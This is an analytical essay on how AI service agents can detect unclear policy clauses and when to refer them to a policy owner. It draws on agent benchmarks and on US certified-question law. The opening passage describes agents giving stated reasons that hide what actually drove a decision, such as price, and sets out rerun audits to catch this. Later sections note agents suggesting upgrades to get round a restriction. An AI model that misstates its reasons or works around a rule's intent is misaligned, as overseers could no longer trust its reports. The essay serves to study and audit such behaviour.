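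METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a more hopeful result in August 2025. When a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it to use it, the model nearly always did so in its visible reasoning. Newer models have since replaced those used in all these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current agent behaves. The METR result is also less reassuring for policies than for hard problems, because an agent can decide that a clause's meaning is obvious with little visible reasoning.

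One reply is that the true cause doesn't matter, just as a judge's reasons need only justify her judgment, whether or not they describe what went on in her mind. That reply is good enough for entries about irrelevance and earlier rulings, because a reviewer can check the sums or the ruling whatever led the agent to write them. It is weaker for entries that call the answer obvious, because the agent is reporting that it has no reasonable doubt. If the real cause was that economy was cheaper, or that the agent's developers reward bookings finished without help, the stated reason will not predict what the agent does next time.

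A company can test an agent's stated reason by rerunning the decision, which nobody can do with a judge. Suppose an agent has recorded that two five-hour flights obviously count separately because the clause refers to flights. That reason doesn't mention price, so price should make no difference. An auditor reruns the booking twenty times with the real fares of €900 and €3,400, and twenty times with both fares set to €900. If the agent books economy every time in the first set but only eleven times in the second, price was influencing a decision that the agent attributed to wording. The auditor needs repeated runs because the same model can answer differently by chance.

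The same method works for other facts that shouldn't matter, such as the traveller's seniority or whether the head of travel is on holiday. But the method can only reveal influences that somebody thought to test, and an agent that behaves the same in every rerun may still have misread the clause.

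## How well AI agents can tell that a policy is unclear

A court of last instance may decide without asking only if it is sure that other courts would find its reading equally obvious. A language model can give either answer to a contested question without any sign of doubt. Asking an AI agent whether a clause is clear is therefore the easiest way to apply this test, but may not be a reliable one.

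An American insurance case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the word. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a model asked about the trampoline gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but gave an unqualified no under other prompts. Someone who saw only one of those answers could think the word was clear.

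Researchers have therefore mostly tried to detect doubt by giving the same unclear rule to several models, or to one model several times, and comparing the results.

### Return requests under Amazon's policy

Amazon accepts returns of most products within 30 days if they are in original or unused condition, but its policy doesn't define that condition. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses gaps like this one to build 40 return requests. In one, a customer wants to return headphones he tested for two hours, a wall adapter he used once and a laptop cover he never opened. Amazon has already warned him about abusing the return service.

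The researchers paired each request with ten invented customer personas, making 400 scenarios. Four models each played the service agent in every scenario: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. A fifth model played the customer. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a refusal, a replacement, a hand-off to a human, or the customer giving up.

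All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. The researchers chose the requests for being difficult, so these rates don't show how often an agent meets an unclear clause in ordinary work. They ran 60 candidate requests three times each on one model and kept the 35 whose outcomes varied, plus five whose outcomes did not.

The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of GPT-4.1 ended the same way 69.5% of the time, but the rate was 46.7% for Qwen, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Borkakoty and colleagues compare these rates with the 4.2%, which exaggerates the difference between models, because two runs can match far more easily than four. Comparing pairs with pairs is fairer. Two runs of the same model agreed 44.7% of the time on average, so they differed more often than not, while pairs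 of models from different companies agreed 26.7% of the time.

Human readers disagreed about the requests too. Expert annotators looked at ten of them and marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. Each request had about four plausible outcomes on average, and the annotators marked the same set only 10% of the time. On average, the outcomes they shared made up 46% of those either had marked. This supports the researchers' view that the ambiguity lies in the requests and not only in the models. It doesn't show that trained clerks would disagree as much, because the annotators marked the outcomes they found plausible, not the one they would choose.

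In a further test on 80 scenarios, the researchers gave the agents extra policy text that resolved each ambiguity, and a model judge rated the agents' adherence to the policy 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. This is only indirect evidence that a ruling would end the disagreement, because the test measured the quality of the agents' work and not whether the models now reached the same outcome. A second group of agents received fixed instructions for resolving the case. On average they did worse than agents with the clarified policy, because the instructions sometimes contradicted the agents' own reasoning. This favours telling an agent what a clause means over telling it what to do.

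Agents handed the case to a human in 16% of conversations, although every request depended on an unclear clause. They had no way to ask a policy owner what the clause meant without handing over the case. The 16% is a poor measure of how often they noticed that the policy was unclear, since an agent may hand off a case because the customer is angry, even when the rule is clear, or may notice that a clause is unclear and decide the case anyway.

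### Gaps in an airline's policy

τ²-bench is a test of customer-service agents. Simulated customers make requests, the agent follows a written policy, and a program compares the resulting bookings or orders with an answer key. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, asked whether the airline and retail policies really allow only one answer. Cao works at Amadeus, a travel technology company.

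The audit began with the policy text alone. Cao checked whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, fits with the other clauses and relies on anything unstated. AI tools suggested possible gaps, and Cao made the final classification. Cao found 17 gaps, 15 of them in the airline policy. The same checks on the clause about "flights over eight hours" would raise questions about the train to the airport (coverage), connecting flights (edge cases), the rest day after "journeys" (fit with another clause) and whether the hours are scheduled or actual (an unstated assumption).

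Cao then examined 1,968 runs, in which GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each attempted 164 tasks four times. Five of the gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of their runs on those seven tasks and 51% on the other 43.

Some of that difference may come from the method. Cao confirmed gaps only in tasks that at least one run had failed, so the tasks that every run passed all went into the comparison group. Seven tasks is also a very small sample. Cao's better argument is that GPT-5, the strongest model on the unaffected tasks, dropped the most, from 64.5% to 32.1%, while the other two dropped about five points each. If the seven tasks were merely harder, the strongest model should have dropped less. GPT-5 often failed because it kept to a defensible reading of the policy that differed from the answer key.

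#### The compensation clause

Two of the seven tasks depend on a clause about delayed flights. If a customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation", the agent can offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". On a strict reading, the agent has to change or cancel the reservation before offering the certificate. On a lenient reading, the clause only describes the usual order of events, so a customer who keeps her reservation can get the certificate too.

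In one task the customer is a gold member travelling alone, and the answer key gives him $50 without any change to his booking. GPT-5 read the clause strictly in all four runs. Mistral issued a certificate in two runs, one for $50 and one for $200. In the $200 run, it used the rate for cancelled flights and counted the passengers on the wrong booking. Kimi's runs stopped on errors before it reached the question.

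All 12 runs failed the other task, which involves three passengers. In one of them, GPT-5 changed the flights to meet the condition and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the answer key. The run scored zero because the flights do not change in the answer key.

A company that tested this clause by running GPT-5 several times on the first task would have concluded that it was clear, because only a different model produced the other reading.

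People have also read the clause differently. Whoever wrote the answer key took the lenient view. The software company Sierra later revised the test as τ³-bench and removed the certificate from both tasks. Researchers at Princeton University keep a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from an earlier version of the test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists the faults that led them to drop the others, including answer keys that issue certificates "without required preconditions", which probably refers to the same clause.

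These later readers may have corrected a mistake. Cao replies that a trained annotator would not have misread a clear clause. The Court of Justice drew a similar inference against France's Conseil d'État in 2018, and Cao's inference has the same weakness. The strict reading fits the sentence better, since "after" normally means that one event follows another. But an agent that knew a colleague had paid out on the lenient reading would have reason to ask the policy's owner.

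#### Upgrading first and changing the flights afterwards

The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets every customer, including those in basic economy, change cabin "without changing the flights". A customer who upgrades to economy no longer has a basic economy ticket, and the policy doesn't settle whether she may then change her flights.

Under the original answer keys, a customer who wanted a nonstop flight could upgrade and then switch, but the agent was supposed to refuse a customer who wanted a later date after a family emergency. The models' answers also varied. Kimi told the first customer that the restriction would still apply after an upgrade, but suggested an upgrade in one run of the second task. GPT-5 also took the upgrade route in one run for the second customer, and in another it raised the idea but declined for a different reason.

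τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had flagged, without altering a word of the policy. In the revised version, the first simulated customer asks for the upgrade and then, separately, for the new flight. The second refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Cao describes these as opposite answers under one clause.

That is a fair description of the original answer keys but slightly too strong for the revised tasks, because when the customer refuses to upgrade, the task doesn't test whether upgrading would help. Cao proposes a sentence that fits both results and would bar agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer asks for one. But nobody has added that sentence to the policy, so the same question will come up with the next customer who would gladly upgrade but doesn't think of it. A company makes the same mistake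 when it corrects one traveller's ticket after a complaint but doesn't change the clause or the agent's instructions.

#### Why the retail gaps did no harm

The two gaps in the retail policy affected no tasks. One is that the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. The software prevents this, because modifying an order changes its status and the tools then reject further changes. The airline agent has to check more itself, and the airline policy warns that the tools do not check whether a customer qualifies for compensation.

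Cao concludes that a gap matters when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce, but acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, since there were only two policies to compare. It suggests that a company should first check clauses where the booking system would accept either action. Tightening the tools removes the inconsistency but, like the €1,000 fare filter, leaves an engineer to decide what the policy means.

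### Measuring how far readers disagree

To use disagreement as a sign of doubt, a company needs a way to measure it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a set of reasonable interpreters who each judge whether some conduct complies with a rule. An interpreter counts as reasonable if its method relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and is free of contradictions. They measure disagreement by entropy:

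D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach judgment y, and the sum runs over all possible judgments. D is zero if everybody agrees and highest if the judgments divide evenly. With five interpreters, a yes-or-no question and logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The researchers had five open models interpret 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. Some of these rules are much vaguer than a travel policy. For one of the worst, the models had to decide whether a response indicated "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

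He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the models to interpret them in the same way, for example narrowly or according to their broad purpose. They tried 12 such strategies, most adapted from the canons that judges use to read statutes. The models usually disagreed less than they did with no instruction, though how much each strategy helped depended on the rule.

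Giving every model the same interpretive strategy is useful if the aim is consistency, but it would ruin a test for ambiguity. Five models told to read "flights" narrowly will all count each flight separately, though the head of travel may have meant something else. To find ambiguity, a company should give the models different strategies. He and colleagues do this in another experiment, where one model applies 12 strategies in turn and a second program rewrites the rule until the results diverge less. A company could use the rewritten rule as a draft for the policy owner, but only the owner can adopt it, because removing an ambiguity means choosing a meaning.

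Models can also give contradictory answers when only the wording of a question changes. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the contract covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

This sounds worse than it is, because some versions were convoluted. One asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the customer was not covered, which the researchers admit is hard for people too. GPT-4, the best of the 15 models, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. Three other models gave the same answer for every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A company that only reran that question would find such a model perfectly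 consistent, even though its answer probably doesn't depend on the clause at all.

The study also collected about 30 people's answers to each dispute. GPT-4's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the customer was covered. A model's probabilities can therefore partly indicate how divided people are, although Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating them as confidence. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

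### A test built from sampled readings

These experiments suggest a test that doesn't rely on the agent's own sense of doubt. A company can run it once the agent has found that no earlier ruling settles the point.

1. Write down the clause, the related sections and the facts of the case. Leave out the fares, the traveller's name and the agent's own view, so that they cannot sway the readers.
2. Give this to at least three different models, several times each, in separate sessions. Vary the wording slightly, and ask some of the readers to argue from the text and others from the purpose.
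3. Ask each reader for its interpretation in one sentence and for the action that follows. Don't supply a list of readings, because a reader who sees a list is less likely to find one that is missing from it.
4. Group the answers by interpretation.
5. If a rival interpretation keeps coming up, or if one model consistently holds it, treat the clause as unclear for this case.

The booking system should run the test automatically whenever a new kind of case comes up under a clause. The test is most useful when the agent hasn't noticed that the clause is unclear, and an agent that runs it only when in doubt will miss those cases.

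Suppose three models each apply the clause on "flights over eight hours" five times to the colleague with two five-hour flights. One model counts the flights separately every time, another adds them up every time, and the third adds them up in four of its five runs. In total, six of the 15 answers count the flights separately and nine add them up. The first two models would each pass a test that checks only whether a model agrees with itself.

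A harder decision is how many dissenting answers should count as doubt. The table assumes 15 independent answers, each with a 5% chance of being a slip that looks like a rival interpretation if the clause is clear, and a 20% chance of being a genuine rival interpretation if it is unclear.

| Dissenting answers needed | Clear clauses wrongly flagged | Unclear clauses caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 96% |
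| 2 | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 4% | 60% |

The percentages are calculated from invented error rates, so a company should measure its own by running the test on cases where the policy is clear, such as the eleven-hour nonstop flight, and counting the wrong answers.

A second check can work better than requiring any fixed number of dissenting answers. When only one answer disagrees, the system can show its interpretation and reason to the other readers and ask whether a sensible colleague could hold that view. This should filter out slips, such as a misread flight time, and make it practical to follow up every dissent. The other readers don't vote on which interpretation is right.

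### When agreement is a shared mistake

The models on a panel may all misread a clause in the same way, because they learned from much of the same text. In the return scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed only 21.1% of the time, less than the average for models from different companies, so having the same maker did not make them agree more. This is only a little evidence against shared misreadings, because models mostly disagreed on those requests. A company can learn little from it about the clauses on which all the models agree, which the test would not flag.

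If everyone at the travel desk has always used "flight" to mean the whole journey, 15 readers who know only the policy may agree on the wrong meaning.

A company can estimate how often a unanimous panel is wrong by testing it on questions the policy owner has already answered. It runs the panel without showing it her rulings, then counts the unanimous answers that contradict them. If the panel was unanimous on 40 questions and she had ruled differently on four of them, its unanimous answers were wrong 10% of the time. The error rate on everyday cases is probably lower, because people tend to refer the difficult ones to her.

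### When a split is only noise

Agents also vary when a task has one right answer. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents that handle calls about flights, staff matters and IT support. The researchers wrote the scenarios to remove ambiguity about what the caller wanted and gave each a single correct end state. They still found a median gap of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the accuracy a system reached at its best over repeated trials and the accuracy it reached reliably. Some of the failures came from handling speech, which an agent that works in writing doesn't have to do, but unclear rules cannot explain most of the gap.

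Outcome labels with similar meanings can also create disagreement. Borkakoty and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 airline scenarios and a policy based on Ryanair's. GPT-5's outcome varied between identical runs in 46 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. In the return scenarios, the simulated customer added variation because it did not say the same things each time. Giving every reader the same written facts, as in the test above, avoids variation from the customer.

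### When the outcome hides the interpretation

Most of these experiments compare agents' actions, which are a poor guide to how the agents read the rule, because two agents can share an interpretation and still act differently. Borkakoty and colleagues gave some agents a blunt personality and others a very helpful one, and the blunt ones refused returns more often under the same policy. The $200 certificate came partly from counting the wrong passengers, an error unrelated to what the compensation clause means.

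Agents can also act alike for different reasons. In another of Cao's seven tasks, a business-class passenger has a delayed flight, and the answer key gives her no compensation because she isn't a silver or gold member. That reason is incomplete, because business-class passengers also qualify. An agent could deny compensation for a better reason, which is that she never asked to change or cancel her booking. GPT-5 matched the answer key in all four runs, but this doesn't show which reason it relied on. The two reasons lead to different results if she later asks to change her flight. This is why agents in the test must give an interpretation as well as an action.

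### What newer models may change

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, and the insurance study used models that were already old when it appeared. Better models should make fewer slips, so differences among their answers would be a better sign that a policy is unclear. It is less certain that their answers will be more consistent. GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4.1, but it was consistent about half as often on the return requests and varied more in the airline scenarios. A stronger model may find more defensible readings, or more ways around a restriction, than a weaker one that settles on the first it finds.

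When a company changes a model on the panel, it should repeat its measurements with the same clear cases and past rulings. The old model's rate of stray answers doesn't apply to the new one, and neither does the number of dissents that should count as doubt.

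## Certified questions to US state courts

An AI agent that knows a clause is unclear still has to choose between asking the policy's owner and acting on its own reading. EU law generally requires courts of last instance to refer doubtful questions. When American federal courts apply state law, they can choose whether to ask a state court what it means, and their judges disagree about how often they should.

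### How state law ends up in federal court

A federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states even when no federal law is involved. The traditional explanation is that the founders expected state judges to favour their own citizens. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, traces this history in his dissent from Southwick's opinion in *Stanford v. Brandon Nursing and Rehab. Ctr., L.L.C* (2025) and finds little evidence of such bias, then or now.

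Until 1938, federal judges in these cases followed state courts on local matters, such as the meaning of a state's statutes, but formed their own view of "general law", which covered much of commerce. Because general law had no owner, a federal judge in a state could decide a question differently from that state's highest court, even if the court had answered it several times. In *Erie*, the Supreme Court abolished federal general law, so federal judges needed to know what the state's highest court thought.

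Often that court has never considered the point. A statute may be new, or the people it affects may settle their disputes before any judge rules on them. A federal court can then abstain (leave the question to the state's courts), make an Erie guess, or certify the question.

### Abstaining and guessing

The Supreme Court approved abstention in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Pullman Co.* (1941). Texas regulators had ordered railways to put a conductor in charge of every sleeping car, and on some trains this took the job away from Black porters. The Court did not decide whether the order violated the US Constitution, because Texas law might not have allowed the regulators to issue it. It told the federal court to wait while the parties asked the Texas courts whether the regulators had that power.

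Abstention means a second lawsuit and a long delay. In *Meredith v. Winter Haven* (1943), the Supreme Court held that difficulty in working out state law is not by itself a reason to abstain, so a federal court must normally decide an ordinary contract dispute however unclear the state's law is. Abstention is closer to an AI agent handing off a task than to it referring a question to the policy's owner, because the parties have to argue their case again in another court.

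A federal judge's Erie guess may differ from how she would decide the question herself. She starts with the rulings of the state's highest court in similar cases, the reasons it gave and the remarks it made in passing. She then considers decisions of the state's lower appeal courts, which she normally follows unless she has good evidence that the highest court would disagree. Other states' decisions and scholarly writing carry less weight.

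A federal judge's guess about state law decides the case in front of her but doesn't bind the state's courts. Other federal judges in the same circuit usually follow a published guess by their appeals court until the state's highest court rules otherwise, so a mistaken guess can last for years.

### How certification works

Florida passed the first certification law in 1945, but courts hardly used it until 1960, when the Supreme Court praised it in *Clay v. Sun Insurance*. Almost every state now has a procedure. A question usually goes through these steps:

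1. The federal court checks whether the state's highest court accepts questions from it. New York's, for example, takes them from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial courts.
2. It checks the state's conditions. Usually the answer must be capable of deciding at least part of the case, and no controlling precedent may exist.
3. It decides whether to ask. Meeting the conditions only makes a question permissible.
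4. It issues an order that sets out the facts, the arguments and the question, and it pauses the case, or the part of it that depends on the answer.
5. The state court accepts or declines the question.
6. If it accepts, the parties submit arguments to it, and it answers.
7. The federal court applies the answer and decides the case.

The conditions in the second step resemble the CILFIT exceptions for irrelevant and already answered questions, but they determine when a federal court may ask, not when it must.

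### What the Supreme Court has advised

The Supreme Court has never set a full test for when to certify, but three of its decisions offer guidance.

*Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974) arose after the president of Lum's, a Florida company, told a stockbroker about disappointing earnings, and fund managers sold their shares before the news became public. Shareholders sued in New York to make those involved hand over the profits to the company. Florida law applied, but no Florida court had decided whether to allow such a claim. The federal appeals court in New York predicted that Florida would follow a New York decision and allow it.

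The Supreme Court sent the case back for the federal judges in New York to consider certifying the question. It said that doubt about state law doesn't oblige a federal court to certify, and left the choice to that court's "sound discretion". It thought certification would save time and resources in the long run, and was particularly suitable when federal judges were dealing with the law of a distant state. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, warned that certification still takes longer and costs more than an ordinary decision. The New York judges then certified the question, and in 1975 the Florida Supreme Court rejected the claim, contrary to their earlier prediction.

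In *Arizonans for Official English v. Arizona* (1997), a state employee who spoke Spanish with some of the people she served challenged an amendment to Arizona's constitution that required the state to act in English. Arizona's attorney general read the amendment as covering only official acts, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arizona and other western states, refused to certify the question and struck the amendment down. The Supreme Court threw out that judgment because the employee had left her job. It also criticised the Ninth Circuit for requiring "unique circumstances" before certifying, since a novel and unsettled question is enough. The Court added that federal judges should take particular care before they invalidate a state's law on a reading that its own courts may reject.

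The Court was more cautious in *McKesson v. Doe* (2020). DeRay Mckesson had organised a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, at which an unknown person threw a hard object and injured a police officer. The officer sued Mckesson for negligence. The Fifth Circuit held that Louisiana law allowed the claim and that the First Amendment, which protects speech and protest, did not prevent it. The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to ask the Louisiana Supreme Court about the state law first. State and federal judges are both competent to apply state law, the Court said, so certification before a constitutional ruling is advisable only in "exceptional instances". It found that this case qualified because Louisiana's judges ought to decide whether a protest organiser could be liable for negligence in these circumstances, and because the constitutional question would disappear if they said no.

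State courts later agreed with the federal prediction in two of the three disputes. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected the attorney general's narrow reading in 1998 and struck the amendment down, and Louisiana's court recognised the duty in 2022. Three unusual cases can't show how accurate Erie guesses are, but they do show that the US Supreme Court's advice to certify does not depend on the guess being wrong. In the Arizona and Louisiana cases, the Court mainly wanted to avoid a constitutional ruling based on a reading of state law that the state had not adopted.

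An AI agent can follow the same order when two of a company's texts seem to conflict. For example, the clause on taking the first flight home seems to conflict with the staff agreement when that flight leaves during hours in which the agreement forbids travel. Before reporting a conflict to the legal department, the agent can ask the head of travel whether "first flight" includes flights in those hours. If she says no, the texts don't conflict.

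### Courts that ask often and courts that seldom do

Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether to certify a question. The Fifth Circuit considers three factors: how close the question is and whether state sources can help answer it; comity, meaning respect for the state's interest in settling its own law; and practical limits, such as delay and the difficulty of framing a question that will get a useful answer.

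The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and several neighbouring states, wrote in *Pino v. United States* (2007) that it would not trouble state courts with every arguably unsettled question. When it sees a "reasonably clear and principled course", it follows that course itself. This is a high threshold for certification, but the court did certify the question in *Pino*, which was whether Oklahoma's wrongful death law covered a stillborn foetus that could not have survived outside the womb.

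The difference matters most when state law offers some guidance on a question but doesn't settle it. The Tenth Circuit's standard favours predicting the answer if the guidance points reasonably clearly in one direction. Under the Fifth Circuit's factors, a court could still certify the question because it matters to the state. Parties to similar disputes may therefore get an authoritative answer in one circuit and a prediction in another.

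In 2025 the Supreme Court declined two appeals that could have led it to set a common standard for certification. The first, declined on 30 June, attacked the Ninth Circuit's "uniquely standardless approach" (Setty, *Justices Decline Appeal Over State Law Question Certification*, 2025). Cheri Poe, a life insurance beneficiary with a proposed class action against her insurer, then asked the Court in *Poe* (No. 25-263) which factors should guide the decision to certify, and whether federal courts should explain their decision when a party has asked them to certify. The Court declined her appeal on 14 October (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Hear Life Insurance Beneficiary's Certifying Questions Appeal*, 2025).

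A refusal to hear an appeal doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, so lower courts can't learn the right standard from these refusals. American law therefore still has no nationwide counterpart to the duty in *Remling* for a court to explain why it did not refer a question. A company that gives an agent discretion over when to ask has no reason to copy this gap, since the agent can write down its reason with little effort.

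Oldham objects to how readily the Fifth Circuit certifies questions. He argues that certification undermines the equal standing of state and federal courts, patronises state judges, and has a weak historical basis. He would reserve it for exceptional circumstances. He also thinks its supporters overstate its efficiency, and cites *Clay*, which ended seven years after the lawsuit began and four years after the order to certify.

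*Clay* is weak evidence on efficiency, because it was an early experiment and the Supreme Court heard it twice. Oldham's point about equal standing is stronger, but it concerns how well judges read the law. The reason to ask the state court is its authority, as it was with the EU's supreme courts. A federal judge may understand a Mississippi statute well, but only Mississippi's highest court can give an interpretation that the state's other courts must follow.

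### Stanford v. Brandon Nursing

In 2022 Mark Stanford, a resident of a Mississippi nursing home, flicked a lighter near his oxygen equipment, and the fire gave him second- and third-degree burns. State inspectors found that the home had not supervised him properly, and his guardian sued it for negligence and malpractice. The home argued that the dispute belonged in private arbitration. Stanford's brother, Russell Phillips, had signed an arbitration agreement with the admission papers in 2017, because Stanford could not make his own health decisions and had not chosen anyone to make them for him.

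Mississippi's Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act lists four classes of relatives for this situation: a spouse, an adult child, a parent, and an adult brother or sister. Any member of these classes "who is reasonably available, in descending order of priority, may act as surrogate". Stanford had an adult son who was reasonably available, so the agreement's validity depended on whether a brother could still act.

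Stanford's lawyers argued that priority is a precondition, so the brother had no authority. The home argued that any relative on the list can act and that priority matters only when relatives disagree. It pointed to two other parts of the Act, one that lets a person disqualify another from acting as surrogate and one that deals with an evenly divided class of relatives. At the hearing, the home acknowledged that its position rested on the Act as a whole, not on the Act's express words. The federal trial court agreed with Stanford.

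As Southwick explains, the appeal judges found almost no guidance in state sources. No Mississippi court had addressed the point. The Act copied a model law from 1993, and Mississippi courts may consult the official comments on such a law, but none of the comments helped. The Mississippi Supreme Court had insisted on a strict reading of the Act's plain language, but both sides claimed that the plain language supported them.

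The majority found that all three of the circuit's factors favoured asking, and described an Erie guess in these circumstances as "a leap into the dark". It also considered the question important outside the lawsuit, because it comes up often even though people rarely litigate it. Nursing homes and hospitals rely on relatives' decisions every day. On 20 November 2025 the court certified the question to the Mississippi Supreme Court, with Oldham dissenting.

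The question the federal court sent differs slightly from the one the parties argued about. The court asked whether health care providers must identify qualifying relatives, and make sure that nobody with higher priority is reasonably available, before they rely on a lower-priority relative's decision. If the Mississippi court answers that providers have no duty to search, that would probably help the home, but Stanford could still argue that his brother's signature was invalid because the son was in fact available. The federal judges allowed the state court to address that argument by adding that their wording did not limit its answer.

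An AI agent can make the same mistake by asking about its own duties when the case depends on what the clause means. If it asks "Do I have to check whether the traveller could have taken a nonstop flight?", the owner may answer "no", which leaves open whether the traveller's two connecting flights count together. The Fifth Circuit's added sentence is worth copying because it invites the owner to answer a better question if she sees one.

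#### What has happened since

The Mississippi Supreme Court's *Master Docket Calendar* (2026) lists the case as submitted for decision on 3 March 2026. According to Medical Futility's *Default Surrogates* (2026), the court had not ruled by 8 April, and its ruling is likely to matter outside Mississippi because the Act comes from a uniform law.

In the meantime, on 19 February 2026, the same court decided another nursing home case that may make the question irrelevant, *Manhattan Nursing and Rehabilitation Center v. Hawkins*. A wife had signed an arbitration agreement along with her husband's admission papers. As Mondaq's *Optional Arbitration Not A "Health-Care Decision," Mississippi Supreme Court Rules* explains, the court held by four votes to three that she had no authority to sign the agreement as his surrogate. The home would have admitted him without it, so signing it was not a health-care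 decision. Her priority as surrogate was not in doubt, since a spouse comes first on the list.

If the agreement in *Stanford* was also optional, the brother's signature is invalid however the court interprets the order of priority. In the opinion, Southwick places the agreement among the admission papers but doesn't mention whether Stanford needed it to be admitted. The Mississippi court could still answer, because families and hospitals need to know who may consent to treatment. But a court that answers only questions that affect the case has a reason to reconsider whether to answer this one.

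This can happen faster to an agent than to a court. Suppose the agent has asked the head of travel whether connecting flights count together, and the next morning she bans business class on all trips within Europe. A traveller waiting to fly from Lisbon to Tallinn now gets economy on either reading. The agent should check its open questions whenever the policy changes or a new ruling appears. It should then tell the head of travel that this booking no longer depends on her answer, though she may still want to answer the question for longer trips.

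### What makes judges decide to ask

In an early study that the Ninth Circuit's judges had asked for, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, looked at what makes judges certify. The factors that judges considered most important were:

- the strength of the state's interest in that area of law
- how closely the question in the case fits a question of state law
- whether a court would have to interpret a new or previously uninterpreted statute
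- the need to avoid inconsistency with later state decisions
- the judge's own experience of how useful the state court's answers were.

Delay is not on the list, but the list includes only the most important of the factors the researchers put to the judges, who may consider others. The last item means that a court that gives vague answers will get fewer questions, even when its guidance is badly needed. Similarly, an agent that learns from experience would ask fewer questions of a head of travel who always replies "use common sense". The company might then wrongly conclude that the policy had become clearer.

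Surveying the people who answer an agent's questions can show whether it asks too many or too few. *Certification Comes of Age* (Ripple and Gallagher, 2020) describes a 1995 American Judicature Society survey that asked federal and state judges about certification, including whether courts used it too much or too little. A company could ask its policy owners the same question about its agent once or twice a year. They may be getting too many trivial questions, or they may be learning from complaints about doubts that the agent should have sent them.

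### When the state court declines

A state's highest court can decline to answer a certified question, even after a long wait. In *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life*, a dispute over a life insurance payment in Tennessee, a federal jury awarded Tamarin Lindenberg $3 million in punitive damages. A Tennessee statute capped such awards, in her case at $700,000, and she argued that the cap violated the state's constitution. The federal trial court certified the question to the Tennessee Supreme Court, which declined to answer it seven months later.

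On appeal, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, could have asked again, but in 2018 it made an *Erie* guess and held the cap unconstitutional. The Tennessee Supreme Court has since indicated that it would have upheld the cap. Until that court rules on the cap directly or the Sixth Circuit changes course, federal courts will ignore the cap and state courts will apply it. Two plaintiffs with identical verdicts can therefore receive very different sums, which is the kind of difference between state and federal courts that *Erie* was supposed to end.

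The Sixth Circuit's decision not to ask again was reasonable. The state court had spent seven months on the question without result, and the plaintiff had been waiting for years. But the state court's refusal to answer did not require the Sixth Circuit to strike down the statute. Under *Arizonans for Official English*, a federal court should be cautious about invalidating a state law on its own reading of state law, and the same caution applies after a refusal. A statute is normally presumed valid, so the Sixth Circuit could have kept the cap in place unless it was convinced that Tennessee's judges would strike it down.

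An agent is in a similar position when a policy owner declines to answer. If the head of travel replies that she won't rule on whether a flight's scheduled or actual length counts, the agent may use its own judgment for this booking, but it shouldn't record her refusal as a ruling or as approval of the reading it proposed. It should note the question, the date and any reason she gives. If she says "This comes up twice a year, so decide it yourself," the agent can settle the next case without asking. If she says "I'm rewriting this section in May," it should ask again if the new section is still unclear.

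Silence is harder to interpret than a refusal, because the head of travel may be on holiday or may never have seen the message. The Tennessee court took seven months, but it did tell the federal judge that it would not answer. A company should give its policy owners a similarly clear way to decline, such as a button marked "no ruling", so that an agent doesn't have to guess why it has heard nothing.

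### What an AI agent can take from the American model

The American approach suits questions where a duty to ask would be excessive, such as the meaning of a low-stakes clause that rarely comes up. An agent deciding whether to ask can apply the Fifth Circuit's factors fairly directly.

| Fifth Circuit's factor | Travel agent's version |
|---|---|
| Closeness of the question, and state sources that could help | Do the head of travel's earlier rulings and the rest of the policy point clearly one way? |
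| Comity | Would she expect to make this choice herself? |
| Delay, and difficulty of framing a useful question | Can she answer before the fare expires, in words that will also serve the next traveller? |

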